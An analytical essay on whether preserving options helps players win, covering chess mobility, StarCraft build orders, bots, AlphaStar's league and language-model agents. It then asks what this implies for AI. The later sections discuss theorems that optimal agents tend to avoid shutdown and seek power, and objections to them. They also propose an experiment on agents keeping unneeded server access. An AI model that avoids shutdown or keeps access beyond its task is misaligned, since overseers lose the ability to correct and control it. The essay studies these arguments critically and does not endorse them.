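This explains why leaders simplify, but it makes the claim about preserving options true by definition. If winning is the only option that counts, every move that improves the chance of winning preserves options, whether it opens the position, closes it or exchanges every piece. No game could then provide evidence against the claim.

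Testing the claim requires a way to count options without first judging which position is better. Legal moves are one such count, and by that measure the capture on b7 is a counterexample. It wins White a pawn and a good ending, but it reduces White's legal moves from 44 to 33. Black's rise from 29 to 32, so the capture doesn't restrict the opponent either.

A researcher could also count only reasonable moves, such as those that Stockfish scores within half a pawn of the best one. This count depends partly on value, but the claim could still be false, because a won ending may have only one reasonable move while a level middlegame may have ten. The objection would have some support if leaders who simplified usually had more reasonable moves afterwards. If they had fewer and still won more often, they would be winning by giving up options.

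## Should a real-time strategy program build its economy or attack early?

A program should usually build its economy if it can survive until the extra income arrives, and attack early if its opponent has spent too little on defence. A new base weakens a player for several minutes, because the money could have bought soldiers, but the extra income later pays for a larger army and a wider choice of units.

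### Workers, bases and armies

Most research on real-time strategy uses StarCraft, released in 1998, or its sequel, StarCraft II. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who collect minerals and gas. Players use these to produce more workers, buildings and combat units. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings.

Both players act at the same time, and the game does not stop while they think. Each sees only the area around their own units and buildings, so most of the opponent's preparations are hidden.

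Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Most of these differ only trivially, for example by sending a unit to a slightly different point, so the number of legal moves is a poor measure of a player's real choices.

Income is a better guide to flexibility than army size. A player can spend minerals on almost any unit but can't turn soldiers back into minerals. Stronger units also require a series of buildings. The Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races, have 14 types of unit and 16 types of building, in a tree of requirements up to six steps deep (Tavares, 2018, *Strategic Reasoning in Complex Zero-Sum Computer Games*). A player with a high income can pay for several branches of this tree and choose between them later.

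A build order is the sequence in which a player produces his first units and buildings. An expansion is an additional base. A rush is a surprise attack with forces that the player buys early instead of buildings that would matter later.

### When a worker or a base pays for itself

Churchill and Buro, in *Build Order Optimization in StarCraft*, estimated from professional games that a worker collects 0.045 minerals per frame, the game's unit of time. Since 500 frames last 21 seconds, that is about 64 minerals a minute. Suppose a worker costs 50 minerals and takes 300 frames to produce. It pays for itself after

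300 + 50 / 0.045 ≈ 1,411 frames

or about 59 seconds from the order. A player who expects an attack in 40 seconds should therefore stop making workers and buy soldiers. If the attack is two minutes away, the worker will have collected 115 minerals by then, more than twice its price, although minerals collected in the last few seconds arrive too late to become soldiers.

A base takes longer to recover its cost. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the Nexus, the Protoss base building in StarCraft II, at 400 minerals, and this calculation uses the same price. Suppose the base takes 1,800 frames to build and then produces ten workers, one every 300 frames. Suppose also that the first base is so crowded that these workers would have earned nothing there.

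| Minutes after ordering the base | New workers mining | Minerals spent | Minerals earned | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 400 | 0 | −400 |
| 2 | 3 | 600 | 62 | −538 |
| 3 | 8 | 850 | 409 | −441 |
| 4 | 10 | 900 | 1,019 | +119 |
| 5 | 10 | 900 | 1,662 | +762 |

The new base pays for itself after about 3 minutes 49 seconds. If an attack arrives after two minutes, the player has 538 fewer minerals than if he had not expanded, which is enough for four Dragoons. A Dragoon is a Protoss combat unit that costs 125 minerals and some gas. If the attack arrives after five minutes, the player can afford six more Dragoons than if he had not expanded, as long as he has enough gas and time to produce them.

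The result depends heavily on how crowded the first base is. If it still has room for ten more workers, they can earn the same income there, and spending 400 minerals on a second base gains much less.

### Rush, expand or defend

Each plan tends to lose to one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. A rush tends to beat an expansion because it arrives while the expanding player is still short of soldiers. Expanding tends to beat defending because the defender has spent resources on protection against an attack that never comes. Defending tends to beat a rush because the attacker has damaged their own economy and gained nothing.

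The payoffs below are invented. Each is the win rate minus the loss rate for the player in the left-hand column.

| | Against rush | Against expand | Against defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Expand | −0.6 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Defend | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

An opponent can exploit a player who always chooses the same plan. To prevent this, the player can choose at random, with probabilities r, e and d for rushing, expanding and defending, so that no plan does better than another against him. This is a mixed equilibrium, and here it requires:

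- 0.6e − 0.4d = 0, so that rushing gains an opponent nothing;
- −0.6r + 0.2d = 0, so that expanding gains an opponent nothing;
- r + e + d = 1.

The first equation gives e = 2d/3 and the second gives r = d/3, so the player should rush one time in six, expand one time in three and defend half the time. Rushing has the biggest single payoff in the table but is the rarest choice, because the threat of a rush makes defending common.

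### A cycle among StarCraft programs

Tavares looked for such cycles among eight Protoss programs, known as bots, from a 2015 tournament. He played 100 games between each pair on one map, with the bots' ability to learn from earlier games switched off. Three of them formed a cycle:

- Xelnaga beat Skynet, with a payoff of 0.46.
- Skynet beat CruzBot, with a payoff of 0.68.
- CruzBot beat Xelnaga, with a payoff of 0.48.

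In a cycle of three, each bot's share of the equilibrium is proportional to the payoff between the other two. Xelnaga's share is 0.68/(0.46 + 0.68 + 0.48), or 42%. Skynet's is 30% and CruzBot's is 28%, which match Tavares's figures.

StarCraft may still have a best strategy despite these results. One bot, UAlbertaBot, beat all seven others, with a payoff of at least 0.84 against each. Tavares removed it and Ximp, which beat the remaining six, because otherwise the best choice would always have been the strongest bot. The bots also differ in tactical skill, so the cycle among them may not be one of rushing, expanding and defending.

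*AIUR learning results from AIIDE 2015* lists how often the bot AIUR used each of its openings in that year's tournament, where it could learn from its earlier games. Against Skynet, it attacked early in 74 of 90 games and won 91% of them. Against another bot, it expanded quickly in 58 of 90 games and won 98% of them. The same program did very well with opposite plans against different opponents. But it tried expanding quickly only three times against Skynet, too few to tell how much worse that would have been.

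Tavares then compared twelve methods of choosing a bot, with 1,000 games between each pair of methods. The method that chose bots at random in the equilibrium proportions won about half its games against every kind of opponent. A method that countered the opponent's previous choice won 62% of its games overall and 87% against opponents that always chose the same bot. In *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2021) also conclude that departing from the equilibrium is useful against opponents that choose badly.

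But exploiting an opponent requires up-to-date information. The countering method always chose NUSBot against Skynet and won 94% of those games. When the bots could learn, Skynet learned to beat NUSBot, and the method's win rate fell to 32% because it still used the old payoff table.

### How a program searches for a build order

Once a player has chosen a goal, such as producing two particular units, a program can search for the fastest way to reach it. Churchill and Buro describe each action by how long it takes and what it requires, uses and produces. For example, producing a Dragoon takes 600 frames, requires one building to exist, occupies another, and uses up minerals and gas.

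The search works as follows:

1. Make a simple plan that reaches the goal, and record how long it takes.
2. Choose an action that the player can afford now or will be able to afford later without doing anything else.
3. Jump forward to the moment when he can afford it, and add it to the plan.
4. Calculate the least time that the rest of the plan could take, from the remaining requirements and the resources still to be collected.
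5. If the time used so far plus this minimum is no better than the best complete plan, abandon this plan and try another action.
6. Continue until no plans remain or time runs out, then use the best plan found.

For example, if the best complete plan takes 240 seconds, the program abandons a partial plan that has used 150 seconds and needs at least 95 more.

Churchill and Buro compared the results with 520 build orders from 100 games by professionals and other high-level players. They also tried a faster version of the search, which can order several identical units as one step. In 90% of cases, its build orders were at least as fast as the human player's for plans shorter than about four minutes, and at most 8% slower for longer plans. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, who may have changed their goals during the game.

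The program decides how many extra workers will help it reach its goal sooner, but not whether to rush or expand, because a person or another program has to supply the goal. Making workers first is usually faster when the goal is an expensive army five minutes away, but another worker can't repay its cost in time if the goal is a few soldiers in the next half-minute. A larger economy therefore helps with many different goals, but only distant ones.

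### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, learned which plans to follow as well as how to carry them out. Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies in a game like this. A program may learn to rush, then to defend against rushes, then to expand against defenders, and then to rush again, without becoming stronger overall.

Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained AlphaStar in a league with three kinds of agent:

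- **Main agents** learn to beat everyone, including older copies of the league's members. There was one for each race.
- **Main exploiters** play against the main agents and look for their weaknesses. There were also three of these.
- **League exploiters** look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. There were six.

A main agent plays half its games against past players, and it meets the ones that are harder to beat more often. If x is its chance of beating a player, it meets that player with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive number. With p = 1, and win rates of 90%, 50% and 20% against three players, it would meet them in 7%, 36% and 57% of these games. It therefore plays many games against a rare but effective rush, even if most of the league never rushes.

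When a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches a time limit, the league saves a copy of it. The exploiter then returns to its starting point and searches for another weakness. A main agent that always expanded without enough defence would be an easy target, but Vinyals and colleagues do not report how many weaknesses were of this kind.

After 44 days of training, the league contained almost 900 players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. In a smaller test on one map, main agents reached a rating of 1540 when trained without exploiters and 1824 when trained with both kinds. This difference may overstate the benefit of exploiters, because the test opponents included exploiters from a full league.

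In the league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Narrow strategies beat one another in circles, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones. A program can therefore be a good all-round player even though each simple plan has a counter.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to rank it above 84% of human players. During later training, it lost reward for straying too far from human play, and the main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game. Without this help, a program that can fight with ground units is unlikely to switch to aircraft, because its first clumsy attempts will lose.

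In the smaller test, removing all human data lowered AlphaStar's rating from 1540 to 149, below the easiest built-in opponent's 418. AlphaStar is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaZero about which strategies a program would find valuable on its own. Its official games were also anonymous, so human opponents had little chance to study it and find a counter.

### Language models that forget to expand

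Several recent StarCraft II programs use language models, and some have trouble saving for a second base. Researchers usually test them against the game's built-in opponents. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* lists ten difficulty levels for these opponents. Levels 1 to 7 range from Very Easy to Elite, and the opponent cheats at Levels 8 to 10.

Ma and colleagues first tested a fast model, JEV, that chose one action at a time from a list of actions it could afford. Against the Level 2 opponent, it had not won when the game reached its 20-minute limit. It produced 68 workers but never built a second base, which presumably left the first one badly overcrowded. A second base requires a Nexus, which costs 400 minerals. JEV kept spending its minerals on cheaper things, so it never had more than 335 and expansion never appeared on its list.

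JEV still had options. It bought a building that produces aircraft and two aircraft upgrades, but it never ordered a combat aircraft, so the new choices these purchases opened up were worth nothing.

Ma and colleagues then added a slower model, GPT-6, to set longer-term goals. When GPT-6's plan called for a new base, the program blocked less important spending until it had 400 minerals. It ordered the base between 2:39 and 2:57, first attacked between 7:22 and 8:11, and won all four games at Levels 5 to 7. If a new base takes about as long to pay for itself as in the calculation above, each of these bases had done so before the first attack.

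Refusing some purchases thus gave the program more choices later. The evidence is limited, because Ma and colleagues changed other parts of the program and JEV played only one full game without GPT-6. The combined program also lost its only game at Level 8, where the opponent can see more of the map. Five minutes into that game, its army was worth 900 in resources and the opponent's was worth 1,525. The program may have spent too much on growth or managed its production badly.

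Other programs' prompts could also discourage saving. The prompt for a simple comparison program in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) allows only commands that the program can carry out immediately. A prompt in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) includes a request for advice on the economy but rules out actions that require more resources than the player has. Churchill and Buro's search avoids the problem because it can choose an action first and then wait for the resources it requires.

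*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes another approach, in which the program predicts the results of its planned commands before carrying them out. It then checks whether it will have spare minerals for an expansion and whether its units and buildings will survive. These checks cover both the economy and combat, but the predictions are only as accurate as the program's guess about what the opponent is hiding.

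Thinking also takes time. GPT-6 typically needed about 28 seconds to produce a plan while the game continued, almost half the time a new worker takes to gather the resources spent on it. *Orak* (2025), a set of video-game tests for language models, pauses StarCraft II while the model thinks, so its results do not reflect this delay.

### Paying to see the opponent's plan

A player can reduce the guesswork by scouting, which usually means sending a worker to look at the opponent's base. A second base suggests that the opponent is expanding, while several buildings that produce soldiers suggest a rush.

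The invented payoffs above show how much this could be worth. Suppose the opponent rushes one time in six, expands one time in three and defends half the time. Without scouting, every plan has an average payoff of zero, so the player wins half the games. If he learns the opponent's plan in time, he can defend against a rush, rush against an expansion and expand against a defence. His average payoff is then

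(1/6 × 0.4) + (1/3 × 0.6) + (1/2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.37

which means winning about 68% of games, if there are no draws.

A worker that scouts for a minute collects about 64 fewer minerals, and replacing it costs another 50 if the opponent kills it. These losses are small compared with being 538 minerals short when a rush arrives, but scouting helps only if it can still change the player's choice. If the scout finds a rush after the player has spent 400 minerals on a new base, it is too late to save those minerals, though the player can still stop making workers and buy soldiers.

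The opponent can also change plans after the scout has left. *Using genetic algorithms to find Starcraft 2 build orders* (2010) similarly explains that build orders usually cover only the very early game because players have to react to what they see once they have scouted the enemy.

*High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (2018) describes training a bot to predict hidden parts of the game from what it has observed, checking its predictions against the complete game state. The bot won substantially more games against strong opponents.

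During training, but not in real games, the part of AlphaStar that predicted the result had information about both players' units, including the opponent's hidden ones. In a test against fixed opponents, AlphaStar won 82% of games after training this way and 22% when the predictor had information only about AlphaStar's own units. Much of the difficulty in judging whether an investment is safe therefore seems to come from not knowing what the opponent has built.

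## Do games show that keeping options open is useful for almost any goal?

Games only partly show that keeping options open is useful for almost any goal. They provide good evidence that extra options help players win, but winning is only one goal. Mathematical results about randomly chosen goals supply some of the missing evidence. These results are most convincing when one choice keeps open every option that another does and more, but few real choices are that simple.

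Slater's speculation in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* about contests "from draughts to war" concerns a difference in mobility between opponents, which a player can create by taking moves away from the other side. The modern claim is broader, because preserving its own options is supposed to be useful even to an agent with no opponent.

### The argument in four steps

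The argument from games to goals in general runs roughly as follows:

1. In many games, players with more options win more often.
2. The options help to cause the wins, and they do so for a general reason: the best of many choices tends to be better than the best of a few.
3. Open-ended tasks, such as running a business or doing research, resemble games in the ways that matter.
4. Capable agents will therefore tend to keep their options open, whatever their final goals.

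The evidence for step 1 is strong, provided the claim is about "many" and not "all". In the study of 695 Ludii games, seeking fewer moves was the sole best rule in 19, or about 3%.

Step 2 is partly right. Beal and Smith's matches with random scores show that a preference for mobility can win chess games between equally ignorant players. The general reason is also sound, because adding an option to a set can't make the best member of the set worse, whatever the goal. But the argument assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get the option, that it can recognise the best choice, and that nobody else reacts to the change. In chess, gaining mobility can use up a turn, and the opponent will react.

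### One goal and many positions

Slater, Hartmann and Barthelemy all kept the goal fixed and compared different positions. Testing the claim about goals would require keeping the position fixed and comparing different goals. A chess player who wants all eight of his pawns to stay on their starting squares needs plenty of moves for his other pieces, because otherwise he will have to push a pawn, but a player who only wants the game to end soon doesn't need them. Statistics about who wins don't show how common each kind of goal is.

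General game playing includes games with different goals, such as capturing pieces, connecting two sides of a board or reaching the far end first. But the rules also differ between these games, and in nearly all of them one player's success is another's failure. Misère play is a cleaner comparison because only the winning condition changes, and that change is enough to make spare moves harmful.

Random leaf scores have so far represented a program's ignorance, but they can also represent its goals. A program that scores one final position at 0.9 and another at 0.2 favors the first, and a new set of random scores gives it a new goal. On this reading, Levene and Fenner's domination theorem implies that if one move leaves the player more choices and the opponent fewer, it is best for more of the possible goals than the move it dominates.

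This reading has its own limits. The theorem assumes an opponent who always wants the exact opposite of what the player wants. It also treats the scores of neighbouring positions as unrelated, although a player who wants a particular position will usually be nearly as happy with a similar one. And a program that draws new numbers before every move changes its goal every turn, so its games can't show how a player with one odd but constant goal would fare.

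### A theorem about many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) removes the opponent and varies the goal. It models the world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another, sometimes by chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. The discount rate, γ, sets how much the agent cares about the future. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total of discounted reward.

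In their main example, the agent makes one irreversible choice:

- **Shut down.** The agent enters a single state and stays there for ever.
- **Go left.** The agent enters a room with two further states. It can stay in the lower one, but each time it visits the upper one it must go straight back.
- **Go right.** The agent enters a room with two further states and can stay in either or switch between them.

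Turner and colleagues measure the options available in a state, s, with a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for a state the agent is already in and can no longer affect. The fraction turns the total into an average per step. If the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the values are:

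| Where the agent is | POWER | POWER when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Lower state of the left room | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Either state of the right room | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The 1/2 is the average of one random number and the 2/3 is the average of the larger of two, as in the calculations for random minimaxing. The left room falls between them because the agent can be in the upper state only every other step.

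Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and rearrange it so that the same rewards go to different states, so their theorems do not depend on uniform random rewards. Suppose an agent can end up shut down or in one of three other states, and the four rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of the 24 ways to assign them, so staying active is best in the other 18.

One of their theorems gives two conditions under which an action is optimal for at least as many of these rearrangements as an alternative. First, after some renaming of states, the futures that follow the action must include a copy of every future that follows the alternative. Second, the agent must have no other way to reach either set of futures. Going right meets both conditions when compared with going left, at every discount rate. But the theorem does not guarantee that going right is optimal for strictly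 more rearrangements. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and with random rewards it is equally likely to go either way.

A second theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. When such an agent could settle into either of two sets of long-run outcomes, it tends to end up in the larger set, provided that its other long-run outcomes don't overlap with either one. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but replacing the usual score with arbitrary reward functions, most of which have nothing to do with eating dots. In their example, going left means immediate capture and a "game over" state that never changes, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive.

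Game statistics don't include this comparison, which keeps the position the same and varies the goal. The comparison relies on strong assumptions. The agent plays perfectly in a finite world and can see all of it. The ghosts are part of the maze and follow fixed rules, so the model has no opponent who learns. Turner and colleagues also describe a world in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

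Later work relaxed the assumption of perfect play. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. "Retargetable" means that changing a parameter, such as the agent's reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained agents will seek power under most reward functions, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

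### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether the size of a region should decide where an agent goes. He adds a region called Dreamland to the example. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but it can move freely between the states there, and in every one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

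Thorstad sees two possible replies. One is to accept the conclusion, in which case designers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same. In that case, we can predict little about what it will do from the number of states, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown loses its support too.

In the earlier example, which has one shutdown state and three others, shutdown is best for 25% of the rearrangements. If a Dreamland with nine states replaces shutdown, Dreamland is best for 9 out of 12, or 75%. If the agent values all nine states equally, the figure goes back to 25%.

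The objection does not show that shutdown is as good as staying active for most goals. An active agent can do many things that matter for different goals, while the difference between two ways of counting sheep doesn't matter for most goals. But this reply relies on a judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement can't be derived from the theorem.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. In one of his examples, an agent assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each inner state of the left room, 1 to each inner state of the right room, and 0 to the start and the two entrances, so it will shut down. If we shuffle its eight values at random, shutdown is the sole best long-run choice only about 19% of the time. Thorstad argues that this doesn't make the agent lucky to have the values it has. He would rather help an old lady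 across the street than rob her, and he didn't nearly become a criminal just because there are many other crimes he could commit.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers try to choose good reward functions, but they add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. So the disagreement is largely about how agents get their goals, which neither theorems about rearrangements nor statistics from games can settle.

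Even if options are useful for almost every goal, an agent may not pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without wanting to destroy every competing country, because it may also care a little about the people who live there. Step 4 leaves out this possibility, which is easy to miss in games because a chess program has no goal except winning.

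Games also make it easy to say what counts as helping a goal, since a move helps if it raises the chance of winning. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that arguments that something is useful for almost any goal need a general account of what promoting a goal means. A goal such as being a good friend has no probability of success that an agent could try to raise.

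### More plans, but less certain ones

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards choices that preserve its desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options.

These biases can conflict. In an online discussion, a commenter argued that most random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow replied that an agent who chooses a complete plan and sticks to it is as likely to prefer one plan as any other. Plans that begin by seeking power have an advantage because there are more of them, but they also leave more to chance. He didn't know which effect would be stronger in the commenter's example.

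A small calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a cautious first step leads to one certain outcome, while an ambitious first step leaves a choice between two plans. Each outcome's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

| What each of the two plans leads to | Chance that the ambitious step is better |
|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 67% |
| An even gamble between two outcomes | 62% |
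| A gamble spread evenly over very many outcomes | About 50% |

In the last row, both plans are worth about 0.5 whatever the agent's goal, because good and bad outcomes average out. An agent gains little from having more options if it can't control where they lead.

Critics can reject random desires as a starting point, but Gallow asks them to say which probabilities they would use instead. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly responds to this challenge by assuming only that the probabilities treat all outcomes alike, rule out no goal, and give no weight to agents that value every outcome equally.

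Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. He compares several ways in which position A can offer more power than position B:

| How A compares with B | Choice of an agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | More likely to choose A |
| A also allows a small change in any direction from every lottery in B | Almost certain to choose A |
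| A offers copies of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely to choose A |
| A also allows a small change in any direction from each of those copies | More likely to choose A |

Survival usually fits the first row. An agent that stays active can still do nothing, so it can bring about roughly what would have happened without it, as well as other outcomes. Free information fits too, because an agent can ignore what it learns. In these cases Tarsney gives real support to the claim that options are useful for many goals, but he accepts that most choices involve trade-offs. When a chess player can use his knight either to take a pawn or to occupy the centre, each move closes off some options that the other leaves open.

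He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. His proof compares two positions that give an agent different kinds of power over four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

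| The agent's goal | Chance of success if it rules one out | Chance of success if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Get one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

Which position is more useful depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please. A Go player who is far ahead simplifies the position because, like the agent in the first row, he mainly needs to rule out a disaster.

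Tarsney thinks his results predict most about agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete power, because an agent that can bring about nearly anything can achieve nearly any goal. He thinks they predict less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

### Programs that aim at options directly

Some researchers have made options the goal instead of a means. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later observe. It uses the unit of information that Shannon made famous, the bit:

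empowerment = maximum of I(actions; later state)

I is the information that the later state carries about the agent's actions, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose them. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of different states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. Sixteen reachable states give 4 bits, and 32 give 5. Four doors that each lead to a random room would count as four legal moves, but they give 0 bits of empowerment because the agent's choice of door makes no difference.

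Turner and colleagues describe research on a game between an agent and a person, in which an agent that minimised the person's empowerment behaved like an adversary. Other work found that maximising a person's empowerment produced helpful behaviour. This suggests that a program can help or hinder someone without being told their goal, which is modest evidence that options are useful for more than one goal.

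Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer applied similar reasoning to physical systems in their idea of causal entropic forces. Entropy here measures the variety of paths that a system could follow over a fixed period. The proposed force pushes the system in the direction that increases this variety fastest. A particle in a closed box, for example, would drift towards the middle, because the walls cut off many of the paths that start near them.

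A chess program that maximised only the variety of its future positions would avoid giving checkmate, which ends the game and leaves no further paths, and would shuffle its pieces instead. Cerioli and colleagues' computer-generated game, in which both sides maximised tension, also stopped making progress. A player with a goal must eventually give up options. Turner and colleagues' POWER differs in that it measures how well an agent could achieve various goals, and is not an instruction to keep collecting options for ever. They also report that it gives sensible answers in some situations where empowerment does not.

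### How open worlds differ from games

According to step 3, open-ended tasks resemble games, but in the games discussed here the players' interests are opposed. Outside such games, other people's options are often useful. A shopkeeper, for example, gains nothing when her suppliers have fewer goods to offer. Thorstad reports a related point from Gallow, that an AI that disempowered humans might close off some of its own options because it would have fewer agents to interact with. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so polite that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order without having taken power from anyone else.

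Cooperation can make it worthwhile to give up options. A tenant who signs a two-year lease may pay less rent because she can no longer leave after three months. Chess and Go players have no use for such promises, so their games provide no evidence about them.

Games also force players to move. Much of the harm from low mobility in chess endings and Othello comes from zugzwang, where a player must move even though every available move makes their position worse. A person or a company can usually wait, so running out of good actions does less damage, and spare moves are probably more valuable in games than outside them.

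However, games may understate the value of options in one respect, at least for agents that care about the distant future, because a game has a fixed end. Options become less valuable as the end approaches, and nothing a player has saved carries over to the next game. Outside games, money, skills and reputation can carry over from one project to another.

Because a game's rules are fixed, a program can list every legal move and test millions of continuations with little effort. Outside games, nobody has a complete list of possible actions, and trying one may be expensive or irreversible. An option is worth little to an agent that can't tell when to use it. But an agent in an open world can discover new actions, so a position with few known options may turn out to have many.

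Finally, people have selected the games that survive. A game in which extra choices hardly mattered would be dull, and players would probably abandon it. Beal expected his effect in nearly all the games that people like to play, but people may like those games partly because choice matters in them. The 695 games in the Ludii study are therefore a biased sample, even of possible games. A fairer sample would include games with randomly generated rules and winning conditions, whether or not anyone would enjoy them.

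### Access for a task or options for their own sake

Step 4 is a prediction about how capable agents will behave, so researchers could in principle test it on AI agents. The evidence is easy to misread, because an agent may seek money, access or computing power just to finish its current task. That behavior shows only that the agent can plan. To support the claim about options in general, an agent would have to keep options its task does not require.

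The StarCraft programs that Ma and colleagues tested in 2026 illustrate the difference between planning and a preference for options. One version saved up for a second base, but it needed the income to win that game, so saving was ordinary planning. The version without GPT-6 never used its building for making aircraft, but poor planning explains this better than a preference for options does.

Thorstad describes an agent from a 2022 experiment that comes closer to valuing options for their own sake. It had learned to collect keys and use them to open chests. In places with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Each key gave it the option to open a chest, but the agent apparently treated the keys as a goal in themselves. This behavior was an accident of its training and does not show that agents with other goals would find keys useful.

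Thorstad doubts that modern language models would make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does during a long task with real tools.

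A better experiment would give agents a wide range of unrelated tasks, along with temporary access to something that none of the tasks requires, such as a second server. After finishing a task, each agent could give up the access or accept a small penalty to keep it. In one version, the agents would know that another task was coming, so keeping the server might be sensible planning. In the other, they would know that no more tasks were coming. Agents that still accepted the penalty in the second version, across most of the tasks, would be treating the option as valuable in itself.
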